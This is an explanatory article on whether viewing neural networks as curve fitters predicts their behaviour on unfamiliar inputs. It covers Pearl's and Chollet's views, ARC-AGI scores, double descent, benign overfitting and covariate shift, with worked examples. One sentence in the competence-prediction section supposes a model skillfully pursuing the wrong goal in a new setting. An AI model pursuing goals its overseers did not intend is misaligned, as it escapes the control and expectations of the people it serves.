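# Does treating neural networks as curve fitting predict their out-of-distribution behavior?

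## What the curve-fitting view says and what it predicts

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each word in a sentence, and outputs another list, such as a probability for each possible label or next word. The number of parameters can range from a few hundred in a toy network to hundreds of billions or more in a large language model.

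Training sets the parameters. An engineer collects n examples, each an input xᵢ paired with the output yᵢ that belongs to it, and starts the network off with random parameters θ. A program then measures the error on the examples, for instance the mean squared error

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. It repeats this step, known as gradient descent, many thousands or millions of times. Language models use a different measure of error, based on the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next, but the procedure is the same.

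The curve-fitting view is that a neural network is a flexible function fitted to examples, and that we can predict its behavior on new inputs from that fact. On this view, training a network is like fitting a straight line to a scatter of measurements, except that the line has only two parameters, a slope and an intercept.

The first half of the view is hard to fault as a description. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher Freeborn (2026) considers a common design in which each layer of the network multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero. A function built that way consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Freeborn trained a small network of this kind on 262,144 grid points around a hilly landscape with a peak and a crater, and the learned surface was made of flat facets. Freeborn concludes that neural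 networks are literally sophisticated curve fitters. The dispute is about the second half of the view, which concerns how much anyone can infer from this about inputs that the training examples did not cover.

### Who holds the view

The best-known statement of this view comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on probabilistic reasoning. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). (Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.) In the same interview he called himself "very impressed", because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. His concern was the kinds of question it can answer. Pearl ranks questions on a ladder: what goes with what, what would happen if someone intervened,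 and what would have happened if things had gone differently. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm, but no one could learn from data on the two alone that forcing the needle down leaves the weather unchanged. Pearl wanted the next step beyond curve fitting to be a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and answer open scientific questions.

Pearl later withdrew part of this. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him about ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl replied that the restrictions of the ladder no longer held, because the models are trained on text, which can contain causal knowledge that people have already worked out. With some prompting, ChatGPT had correctly answered his puzzle about a firing squad, in which the prisoner dies even if one of two riflemen holds fire. But he said "It won't generalize" and still expected it to fail on an inoculation problem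 with the same causal structure, unless someone prompted it again from scratch.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, holds a stronger form of the view. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes deep learning models as "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets", and he applied the same description to language models in a remark reproduced by Willison (2024). Chollet reasons that because the parameters stay frozen after training, a model can only retrieve and blend what it has stored. In his account, a language model has absorbed millions of small text-processing programs, a prompt selects one of them, and the model fails at tasks with no direct equivalent in its training data. He therefore thinks models are limited to "local generalization", meaning success on variations that the training examples cover densely, such as new camera angles on cats and dogs. As evidence, he cites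 language models that added long numbers with about 70% accuracy and did better on more common digits, as one would expect if they were estimating sums from nearby sums. He considers such faults inherent to curve fitting and concludes that larger models would not fix them.

Chollet also built a test of the claim. In each of his ARC-AGI puzzles, a solver sees three or four pairs of colored grids that follow a rule unique to that puzzle, and must produce the output for a new grid. Between 2019 and early 2025, by Chollet's account, developers scaled up their basic language models about 50,000-fold, but scores on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing. Chollet accepted this as a sign of genuine fluid intelligence. He credited it to search and learning during the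 test, which a curve fixed after training can't do.

His further claim, that state-of-the-art models remained stuck on the harder puzzles, is now out of date. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions or a stated goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed its successor, GPT-6.2, at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions of the test. Scores still depend heavily on the setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the plainer software, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. Even so, the puzzles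 were designed to defeat a system that only retrieves and blends. Chollet's version of the curve-fitting view could still hold for networks that answer without any reasoning or learning at test time, but the strongest current systems no longer work that way.

Statisticians have an older version of this view. John von Neumann reportedly joked that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth. If a function is flexible enough to fit any data, a good fit is no evidence that the function is right, and its next prediction is liable to be wrong. Zack M. Davis and others have since used the curve-fitting view in arguments about AI safety.

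### New inputs and what decides the answer

Training examples come from the training distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of input and answer. Most statistical guarantees about learning apply to new examples from the same distribution. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution, in which some inputs are rarer, more common or never seen in training.

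Covariate shift is milder than other kinds of change, because the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Suppose an estate agent trains a network to price homes by floor area, using only small flats, and then applies it to mansions. If price depends on area by one fixed rule, this is covariate shift, and a network that had learned the rule would still price mansions correctly. If the housing market crashes, however, the price for a given area changes, and the network could not have learned the new price from the old examples. Tests of the curve-fitting view are fairest under covariate shift, because the rule that held in training still gives the right answers.

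Whether a learner finds the rule depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one function rather than others that fit the data equally well. The network's design, starting parameters, training procedure and length of training all contribute to this bias.

### Bias, variance and noise

The textbook version rests on an identity. Suppose the right answer at a point x is f(x) plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A learner fits a function to one training set and predicts f̂(x). A different training set from the same source would have led to a somewhat different prediction, so let m(x) be the average prediction over all the training sets that might have come up. The error on a new observation y then splits into three parts:

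y − f̂(x) = (f(x) − m(x)) + (m(x) − f̂(x)) + noise

Square both sides and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because the second part and the noise each average to zero and are independent of one another. What is left is

expected squared error = (f(x) − m(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − m(x))²] + σ²

The first term is the squared bias, the error that comes from a model being too rigid to represent the true function. (This "bias" is an amount of error, unlike "inductive bias", which is a preference among functions.) The second is the variance, the error that comes from the fitted model changing with the training sample. The third is noise, which no model can remove.

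The bias-variance identity holds for any learner at any x, including large models and unfamiliar inputs, so no experiment on neural networks could contradict it. The textbook prediction comes from adding the claim that more parameters lower the bias and raise the variance. In ordinary linear regression, that claim is exact. With p parameters and n examples, where p is no larger than n, the variance averaged over the training inputs is σ²p/n, so each extra parameter raises it by σ²/n. At first the bias falls by more than the variance rises. Past some size, the bias can fall only a little further while the variance keeps rising, so the expected error follows a U-shaped curve.

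### Three meanings of "interpolation"

People who hold the curve-fitting view often say "networks interpolate, they don't extrapolate". "Interpolate" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the slogan can be true under one and false under another.

In learning theory, a model interpolates the training data when it fits every training example exactly, including the noise, so that f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ for all i. This condition does not determine the model's output at any other input.

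Geometrically, a prediction is interpolation when the new input lies inside the region that the training inputs span, and extrapolation when it lies outside. When each input is a single number, the region is the interval from the smallest training input to the largest. When each input is a list of numbers, the region is the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs. Photographs and sentences become such long lists that some researchers argue practically every prediction about them is extrapolation.

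Chollet uses "interpolation" differently, to mean predicting near the data in the network's representation, which is the pattern of activity an input produces inside the network, treated as a point in space. Natural images fill only a thin, curved part of the space of possible pixel patterns, and a network learns to flatten that part out. A photograph can lie outside the convex hull of the training photographs and still produce activity very similar to theirs.

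An experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which Freeborn recounts, shows that the same test can be interpolation or extrapolation depending on how the inputs are described. Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It succeeded on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, testing the network on 7 is interpolation, because 7 lies between 6 and 8, well inside the training data. But for a network that receives binary digits, the same test is extrapolation, because 7 ends in 1 and every number in training ended in 0.

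### Eleven points and a polynomial

A small example separates these meanings with numbers that anyone can check. Take the function 1/(1+25x²), a smooth bump with height 1 at x = 0, and record its value at eleven equally spaced points from −1 to 1. Exactly one polynomial of degree 10 or less passes through all eleven, and its error has a closed form:

p(x) − 1/(1+25x²) = −x²(x²−0.04)(x²−0.16)(x²−0.36)(x²−0.64)(x²−1) / [0.004526 (x²+0.04)]

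The numerator is zero at each of the eleven points, as expected. The fit is decent near the middle. At x = 0.1, the polynomial gives 0.84 and the true value is 0.80. At x = 0.95, still between two data points, it gives 1.92, while the true value is 0.04. At x = 1.5, outside the data, it gives about −3,800, while the true value is 0.017. At x = 2, it gives about −122,000.

The polynomial interpolates its data perfectly in the first sense, and at 0.95 it also interpolates in the geometric sense, yet its value there is badly wrong. Carl Runge described this effect in 1901. More data does not always help, since with 21 equally spaced points and a polynomial of degree 20, the worst error inside the interval rises to about 60.

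The error is entirely bias rather than variance, even though the model is very flexible, because the recorded values contain no noise and the same eleven points give the same curve every time. Much of the error comes from the spacing of the points. If the eleven points bunch toward the two ends in the pattern known as Chebyshev points, a degree-10 polynomial stays within 0.11 of the true function everywhere between −1 and 1. At x = 1.5 it still gives about −590, because the highest powers of x dominate outside the interval whatever the data were.

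### Four predictions

The first prediction, the capacity prediction, is that past a certain size, a more flexible model does worse on new data. This follows from the U-shaped error curve. An experimenter can test it by training larger and larger models on the same data, beyond the size at which they fit every training example, and measuring their error on new examples. If the error keeps falling, the prediction fails.

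The distance prediction is that the farther an input lies from the training data, the less training should affect the output and the larger the errors should be. Fitting determines a function's values at the training examples, and smoothness partly constrains its values nearby, but nothing constrains them farther away. The prediction fails if accuracy stays high far from the training data, or if training on a narrow set of examples strongly changes the output on largely unrelated inputs.

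The prediction that a data point's influence fades with distance holds only for curve fitters that work locally. The polynomial does not. Raising the middle of its eleven data values, at x = 0, by 0.01 raises the curve by 0.007 at x = 0.1 but lowers it by about 119 at x = 1.5. If straight segments join the same points instead, moving the middle one has no effect beyond 0.2 on either side. Applying the prediction to neural networks therefore assumes that they also work locally.

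If the data no longer control the output far away, only the form of the fitted function is left to determine it. The default-shape prediction is therefore that the output far from the data follows that form rather than the true function. A polynomial goes to plus or minus infinity at a rate set by its highest power. A function made of linear pieces eventually reaches its last piece and continues in a straight line. This prediction is the most exact of the four because the shape can be worked out before anyone looks at the answers. A network that kept following a curved true function far beyond its examples would refute it.

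The competence prediction is that a fitted model does not act competently in ways its examples do not show. Of the view's predictions, it matters most in public argument and is the most loosely derived. The reasoning is that a blend of stored examples may look sensible near those examples, but there is no reason for it to produce a plan, a proof or the pursuit of a goal far from them. Chollet expects models that meet anything unlike their training data to "break in absurd ways". Pearl said that systems trained by trial and error on games such as chess could not infer anything about a move they had not tried, or work out what two interventions would do together. It would count against the prediction if a model solved a problem that nobody had solved before, or if it skillfully pursued the wrong goal in a new setting rather than acting incompetently.

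Pearl's change of mind about text shows why the curve-fitting view is hard to test. When the training examples include most of what people have written, it is hard to say what they "do not show", and a defender of the view can usually suppose that they included something similar. The strongest tests use questions whose answers did not exist when training ended.

### Naming the inductive bias in advance

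When a result contradicts one of these predictions, people often reply that the network is still a curve fitter, just one with a helpful inductive bias. That is true, but it would be equally true if the result had gone the other way.

To see this, return to the eleven points. Let ω(x) be the product of the eleven factors (x − xᵢ), which is zero at every data point. Add any multiple of ω(x) to the polynomial, and the new curve fits the data just as perfectly. At x = 1.5, ω is about 26, so by choosing the multiple one can make the curve take any value there at all, 0.017 included. The data and the demand for a perfect fit settle nothing about x = 1.5. Whatever a learner outputs at that point comes from its inductive bias, and three ordinary biases give very different results on identical data:

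| Rule for choosing among curves that fit | Largest error between −1 and 1 | Output at x = 1.5 (truth: 0.017) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-degree polynomial | 1.92 | −3,814 |
| Straight segments, the last one extended | 0.07 | −0.012 |
| Shortest formula | 0 | 0.017 |

The last row is fairer than it looks. From the middle outward, the recorded values are 1, 1/2, 1/5, 1/10, 1/17 and 1/26, and a reader can find the function by noticing that each denominator is a square number plus one. A learner that preferred short formulas could find it the same way. It would still be fitting a curve, but its predictions would be right at any distance from the data. Which formula is shortest depends on which symbols are allowed, so even this bias isn't fully specified until someone chooses them.

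Each row of the table is a prediction because someone stated the rule before computing the output. People writing about neural networks often start with the result and then propose a rule to explain it. Freeborn notes that researchers commonly explain the success of very large networks by saying that training methods tend to favor simpler solutions. That may well be right, but it is a prediction only if it includes a measure of simplicity that lets one calculate, before the test, which function training will select and where that function will go wrong.

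The same goes for distance in a network's representation. When a model does well on an unfamiliar game, one can always say that the game must have been close to the training data in that representation. It would be evidence for the curve-fitting view if somebody chose the layer, measured the distance to the nearest training examples and forecast the score from it, but closeness can't explain the score when the score is the only sign of closeness.

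## Double descent and the number of parameters

The capacity prediction is the easiest of the four to test, and the results contradict it as stated. Researchers still disagree about whether the results also contradict the statistical theory behind it.

### Networks that fit random labels

The doubts grew out of an experiment that varied the training labels rather than the size of the network. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a network could fit the labels only by memorizing them. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters for 50,000 images, still reached 100% accuracy in training, but it scored 9.78% on new photographs, which is about chance. With the true labels and the same settings,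 it also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on new photographs. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

The network was the same size in both CIFAR-10 runs, so its size cannot explain the 76-point gap between them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that training error stayed near zero with random labels. Under classical theory it should have been high, because a network that generalizes should be too simple to fit noise. Regularization, which is any technique that discourages complicated fits, did not account for the good score either. Inception scored 89.05% with two such techniques, only about three points more than with neither.

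In the same experiments, a plain fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters also fitted the true labels perfectly but scored only 52.39% on new photographs. The two networks had nearly the same number of parameters, yet their scores differed by 33 points because their designs gave them different inductive biases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from the random-label results that guarantees based on architecture alone are usually too weak to be informative.

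### The second descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) varied the number of parameters in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They began with a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values, so training sets only the N weights of the second layer. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. As N grew, the test error first fell and then rose, following the textbook U-shaped curve. It peaked at N = 10,000, the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. At that size the model was useless for classifying new digits. With still more parameters the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U, a pattern the paper named double descent.

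Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve when they trained both layers. With 4,000 digits and ten outputs, the threshold was at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. They explained the second descent by arguing that a larger family of functions contains smoother ones that also fit the data, and that common training methods tend to find them. In a small demonstration with ten data points, the fitted curve's coefficient norm, which measures the size of its weights, was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

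In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in networks that people used in practice. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of varying width on CIFAR-10, with 15% of the training images mislabeled. Test error peaked at the width where the networks could only just fit the training set. The standard ResNet18, the widest they tried, was well past the peak. Adding label noise or training data increased the network size needed to fit the training set, and the peak moved with it. As a result, some models in one translation task did worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000.

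The peak depends heavily on label noise. Without added noise, Nakkiran and colleagues saw only a plateau for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, though they did see a peak on CIFAR-100. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports no peak for two-layer networks on clean MNIST digits and a clear peak when 10% or 20% of the labels were corrupted.

Nakkiran and colleagues also replaced the parameter count with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number, and consistent with their hypothesis, they found that a large network's test error could fall, rise and fall again during a single run. They acknowledged that the hypothesis was informal, since they had no principled cutoff for "almost no error" and could not predict the width of the region where test error peaks.

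The capacity prediction therefore fails as a claim about the number of parameters. It holds only near the interpolation threshold, and bigger models do better beyond that region.

### Where the peak comes from

The same peak appears in linear regression, where one can derive it exactly. Suppose there are n examples with p features each, every feature is an independent standard normal variable, and the outputs are a linear function of the features plus noise of variance σ². When p is at most n, least squares has one solution. When p is larger, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and gradient descent started from zero finds it.

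To isolate the effect of noise, suppose that all the true coefficients are zero. Whatever the fitted model predicts is then error, and its expected square on a new input equals the sum of the squared fitted coefficients. For p below n, feature j adds σ²/Dⱼ to that sum on average. Here Dⱼ is the squared length of what remains of feature j, as a column of n values, after regressing it on the other p − 1 features. The remainder has n − p + 1 free dimensions, so Dⱼ is a sum of that many squared standard normals, and the mean of its reciprocal is 1/(n − p − 1). Adding up the p features gives

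variance from noise = σ²p/(n − p − 1), for p < n − 1

Above the threshold, the examples take the place of the features. What matters is how much of each example lies outside the span of the other n − 1, and that remainder has p − n + 1 free dimensions. The same steps give

variance from noise = σ²n/(p − n − 1), for p > n + 1

With n = 100 examples, the variance is about 1.0σ² at p = 50 features, 10σ² at p = 90, 11σ² at p = 110 and 0.11σ² at p = 1,000. Near p = n, each feature is almost a combination of the others, so fitting the noisy outputs takes very large coefficients. With 1,000 features, each example differs from the others in many directions, so small coefficients are enough.

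These figures are for new inputs. The textbook formula σ²p/n, which averages over the training inputs, gives only 0.9σ² at p = 90.

Bias rises as variance falls, so the larger model is not necessarily better. The minimum-norm solution can recover only the part of the true coefficients that lies in the space spanned by the n training inputs. On average, that part accounts for n/p of the coefficients' squared length, so the unrecovered part contributes an error of (1 − n/p) times the signal's variance. Squared bias makes up (1 − n/p)² times the signal's variance, and the rest of this error is variance from the random sampling of training inputs.

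Suppose that only the first 50 features matter, in equal measure, and that together they contribute 10σ² to the variance of the outputs. The expected errors with 100 examples, in units of σ² and leaving out the noise in the new observation itself, are:

| Features | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
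| 150 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

The error falls again here, but the lowest point in this second descent, near 150 features, is more than five times the error of the 50-feature model. With more features, the error climbs toward 10σ², the error from always predicting zero.

The outcome reverses if every feature carries some signal. Suppose each feature is the target plus its own independent noise, with the target and noise both having variance 1. With 100 examples, the best regression below the threshold uses 49 features and has a mean squared error of 0.040. At 98 features the error is 1.0, no better than ignoring the features. At 1,000 features it is about 0.0012. The extra features help here because the minimum-norm solution spreads its weight over many noisy copies of the target, which averages out their noise.

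Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, derived a similar contrast for a model closer to a neural network. They found that in plain linear regression, where each new parameter brings a new input feature, variance falls and bias rises past the threshold. In a two-layer network with a random first layer, where the number of input features is fixed and extra parameters only add combinations of those features, both bias and variance fall.

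### Whether statistics needed rethinking

Zhang and colleagues put the call for rethinking in their title. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that none of this is peculiar to neural networks, and traces reports of double descent back to 1989. Wilson's explanation is a soft inductive bias, which means a preference for some solutions that rules none of them out. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 whose training objective adds a penalty

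Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

on the coefficient wⱼ of each power xʲ. High powers cost more, so the fit uses them only when the data demand it. Wilson shows this polynomial following simple data simply and also passing through pure noise. An older statistical method, the Gaussian process, likewise fits CIFAR-10 with partly corrupted labels perfectly, and still does reasonably well on new images.

Wilson also points to an older kind of guarantee based on bits instead of parameters. With high probability, a model's error on new data is at most its training error plus a term that grows with the square root of the model's compressed file size and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. One such bound guarantees an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. Compressed file size is a specific measure of simplicity that anyone can calculate before the test, and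 most appeals to simplicity don't provide one. But the bound only limits the error rate. It can't be used to identify which inputs the model will get wrong, and it assumes that the new examples come from the training distribution.

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the U-shaped curve still holds and that the second descent comes from how the horizontal axis counts parameters. They reexamined the experiments of Belkin and colleagues on models other than neural networks. In the decision-tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first added parameters by growing more leaves on a single tree, then, when the tree could grow no further, by averaging more trees. Each method on its own gave an ordinary U or a steady decline in error, and the peak appeared exactly where the experiment switched from the first method to the second. By switching earlier,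 Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it.

A similar switch occurs in linear regression when the number of raw features, p, exceeds the number of training examples, n. The minimum-norm solution is then equivalent to building n summary features from the inputs alone and fitting a coefficient to each. Adding more raw features improves the summaries, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

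Their replacement for the parameter count measures how strongly a prediction depends on individual training outputs. In all the models they studied, the prediction at x is a weighted sum of the n training outputs, with weights s₁(x), …, sₙ(x). The effective number of parameters is n times the average of Σsᵢ(x)² over the inputs of interest. For a method that averages the k nearest examples, it equals n/k.

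The formulas derived above give the effective number of parameters for the regression with 100 examples, since the variance from noise is σ² times that same average. It is about 102 at p = 50, 1,111 at p = 110 and 11 at p = 1,000. By this measure, the model with 1,000 features is the simplest of the three. Its error in the table also looks like the error of a model that is too simple, with little variance and much lost signal. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

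That rescues the capacity prediction, but one can no longer infer a model's complexity from its size, and the effective number of parameters depends on which inputs it is computed for. Curth and colleagues also left deep networks out of their study.

Researchers also disagree about what should replace the parameter count. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) instead uses effective dimensionality, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where the λᵢ measure how sharply the training error curves in each direction of parameter space and α is a constant. Effective dimensionality closely tracked the test loss of ResNet18 networks, and Wilson relies on it. Curth and colleagues object that it does not fall past the threshold in linear regression. They are right about the regression above if α stays fixed, because adding features past the threshold makes the n nonzero λᵢ larger, so effective dimensionality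 rises slowly toward n while the variance falls.

### One fit or an average of many

A newer account puts the blame for the peak on the use of a single fitted model. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, start from the fact that a model's test loss is also a code length, the cost of recording the right answers using the model's probabilities. They prove that the excess loss is at most the sum of four terms:

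- an adjustment for the model family not containing the truth
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing which member of the family is right, which can only grow as the family grows
- the cost of an imperfect prior, meaning the weights given to the members before seeing data
- the extra cost of using the single best-fitting member instead of averaging over the plausible ones

To examine the last term, they trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomized. Networks trained in the usual way showed the peak. They then approximated an average over plausible networks by adding noise to the training steps and averaging the predictions from eight long runs. Those averages showed no pronounced peak at any width.

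Cheng and Spiegel repeated the comparison with completely random labels, where the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of 10% and has a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. At width 14, the usual networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they made confident predictions about random labels. The averaged prediction had a loss of 2.303. Since the architecture, training data and number of parameters per network were the same, the size of the model family cannot be the whole cause of the peak. Cheng and Spiegel don't claim to have shown that the last term in their inequality dominates everywhere. The inequality gives only an upper limit, they did not estimate its other terms for the networks, and their noisy runs may not have sampled the plausible networks properly.

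### How much the peak matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent is an edge case. Engineers normally regularize their models or stop training early, and either step tends to remove the peak. They note that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Nakkiran and colleagues had also found that well-timed early stopping removed many of the double descent effects they observed, although one peak on CIFAR-100 remained.

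When error falls steadily as models grow, with no peak, the models may still be too small to fit their training data exactly. They would then be on the left side of the textbook U, where classical theory also predicts that larger models do better. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network would need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly, one for each combination of a million images and a thousand classes, and many ImageNet networks were smaller than that. Wilson likewise notes that many large language models are not overparameterized. Stronger evidence against the capacity prediction comes from models that fit their training data exactly and keep improving as they grow.

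### Double descent under covariate shift

All the errors so far are for new examples from the training distribution. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, worked out how covariate shift changes them. For linear regression with fewer features than examples, the expected error becomes

σ²p/(n − p − 1) × the average of rᵢ/λᵢ

where λᵢ is now the variance of the training inputs in direction i and rᵢ is the variance of the new inputs in that direction. Without a shift, the last factor is 1. Suppose that half the directions have variance 1.9 in training and the other half 0.1, and that the two halves trade places in the new data. The overall spread of the inputs is unchanged, but the factor is 9.5, because the new inputs vary most where the training inputs hardly varied.

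The error on data from the training distribution is σ²p/(n − p − 1) whatever the λᵢ are. Two regressions can therefore have identical test errors and differ almost tenfold in how much their error increases on the same new data. Even in this simple case, lower error on the training distribution does not guarantee lower OOD error.

Tripuraneni and colleagues then analyzed two-layer networks with a random first layer. Double descent still occurred when the test data were shifted. Past the threshold, adding features also narrowed the gap between the error on shifted and unshifted data. The shifted error was an exact linear function of the unshifted one, with a slope of at least 1 for harmful shifts. Adding features lowers both errors along this line but doesn't change its slope or intercept, which depend on the shift.

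These results assume normally distributed inputs with the same overall scale before and after the shift, no explicit regularization, and a limit in which such networks can learn only linear functions. They cover changes in how often different inputs occur, but do not show what a network does far outside its training range.

Regularization also gives less protection under a shift. The peak in error vanished when Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the regularization strength to minimize error on the shifted data, but a peak remained under hard shifts when they chose it using the training distribution, which is usually all an engineer has. The two choices gave the same result only for models with many more features than examples.

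## Fitting noise without harm, and what a change of data does to it

Many of the large networks in the double-descent experiments fitted mislabeled images exactly and still classified new images well. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. It seems to conflict with the curve-fitting view, since a curve that passes through wrong values should also be wrong nearby. Linear regression shows how a perfect fit to noise can be harmless on data like the training data, and how the same fit can cause errors when the inputs change.

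### Spreading noise over weak directions

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution overfits benignly. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Choose directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances. Set aside the k strongest directions. Two "effective ranks" then measure how many directions remain:

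r_k = (Σ λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where each sum runs over i > k. If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal their number. If a few of them dominate, both ranks are smaller.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least some constant times the number of examples n. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, when k* is small compared with n, noise of variance σ² in the training outputs raises the expected error by

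σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*)

up to constant factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The second is the cost of fitting the noise exactly, and it is small when R_k* is much larger than n. In words, the fit spreads the noise over many directions in which the inputs barely vary. A new input barely varies in those directions either, so the noise hardly changes its prediction.

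The model must also learn the true function, which requires r₀ to be small compared with n. The earlier regression with 1,000 equally varying features failed this condition, with an r₀ of 1,000 against 100 examples, and it lost nine tenths of the signal. Benign overfitting therefore needs a few strong directions that carry the signal and a great many weak ones that absorb the noise.

Overfitting is benign only for some patterns of variance in the data. Bartlett and colleagues showed that when there are infinitely many directions and the k-th has variance 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. It is benign for many more patterns when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

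### A shift that brings the noise out

Suppose there are 100 training examples with noise of variance 1. The inputs have variance 1 in one strong direction and 0.0001 in each of 10,000 weak directions. The true answer depends only on the strong direction, with a coefficient of 1. Excluding the strong direction, r₁ = R₁ = 10,000, so the formula gives 1/100 + 100/10,000. The first term is 0.01 for estimating the strong coefficient, and the second is another 0.01 for fitting the noise.

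The second 0.01 is the variance that the fitted noise adds to the prediction on a new input. The weak part of each training input has a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, and the weak parts of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of around 0.01. To absorb the noise εᵢ in example i, the fit adds roughly εᵢ times the weak part of that input to the coefficients. This moves the prediction for example i by εᵢ but moves the prediction for any other input by only about 0.01εᵢ. On a new input, the 100 contributions add up to a variance of 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

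The squares of the weak coefficients now sum to about 100. If the weak directions have variance 0.01 in deployment, they contribute 100 × 0.01 = 1.0 to the same fitted model's error, a hundred times as much as before. The table compares this model with two alternatives. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the sum of squared training errors, here 10 times the sum of squared coefficients, so it does not fit the noise exactly. The errors exclude the noise in the new observation.

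| Model | Error on the original distribution | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm perfect fit | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Ridge regression | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Regression on the strong direction alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On the original distribution, an engineer would have little reason to reject the perfect fit. With noisy test labels, its measured error would be 1.02, compared with 1.01 for the regression on one direction. Detecting that difference would take more than a thousand test examples. As in the earlier example of covariate shift, the test error does not indicate how much a shift could increase the error.

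The engineer could have noticed the shift itself without labels, though, because the weak coordinates are typically ten times as large in deployment as in training.

### Which shifts leave the benefit intact

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, extended the theory to covariate shift. Let τᵢ be the variance of the new inputs in direction i. Given enough examples and a high effective rank in the weak directions, the error from noise is at most a constant times

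σ²(k/n × A + n/R_k × B)

A is the average of τᵢ/λᵢ over the k strong directions, and B is Σ λᵢτᵢ / Σ λᵢ² over the weak ones. Without a shift, both are 1. In the worked example, A is 1 and B is 100, so 0.01 becomes 1.0.

The benefit therefore remains if the new inputs vary about as much as the old ones in the strong directions and their total variance in the weak directions is no larger. How that weak variance is distributed makes no difference to B in the example. If all of it moved into a single weak direction, the variance there would rise from 0.0001 to 1, but the squared coefficient is only about 0.01, so the expected added error would still be 0.01.

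More weak directions reduce the damage without removing it. If the example had 100,000 weak directions with the same total variance, the noise would add 0.001 to the error before a hundredfold shift and 0.1 after it.

Tang and colleagues also constructed a case where ridge regression does badly at any penalty. Training inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in roughly √n others, where n is the number of training examples, while deployment inputs vary strongly in all of them. Ridge regression's error then can't fall faster than 1/√n as n grows. Principal component regression, which estimates the strong directions and ignores the rest, has an error that falls as 1/n. With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, that is an error of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. But principal component regression relies on the signal lying in the strong directions, which a low training error doesn't guarantee.

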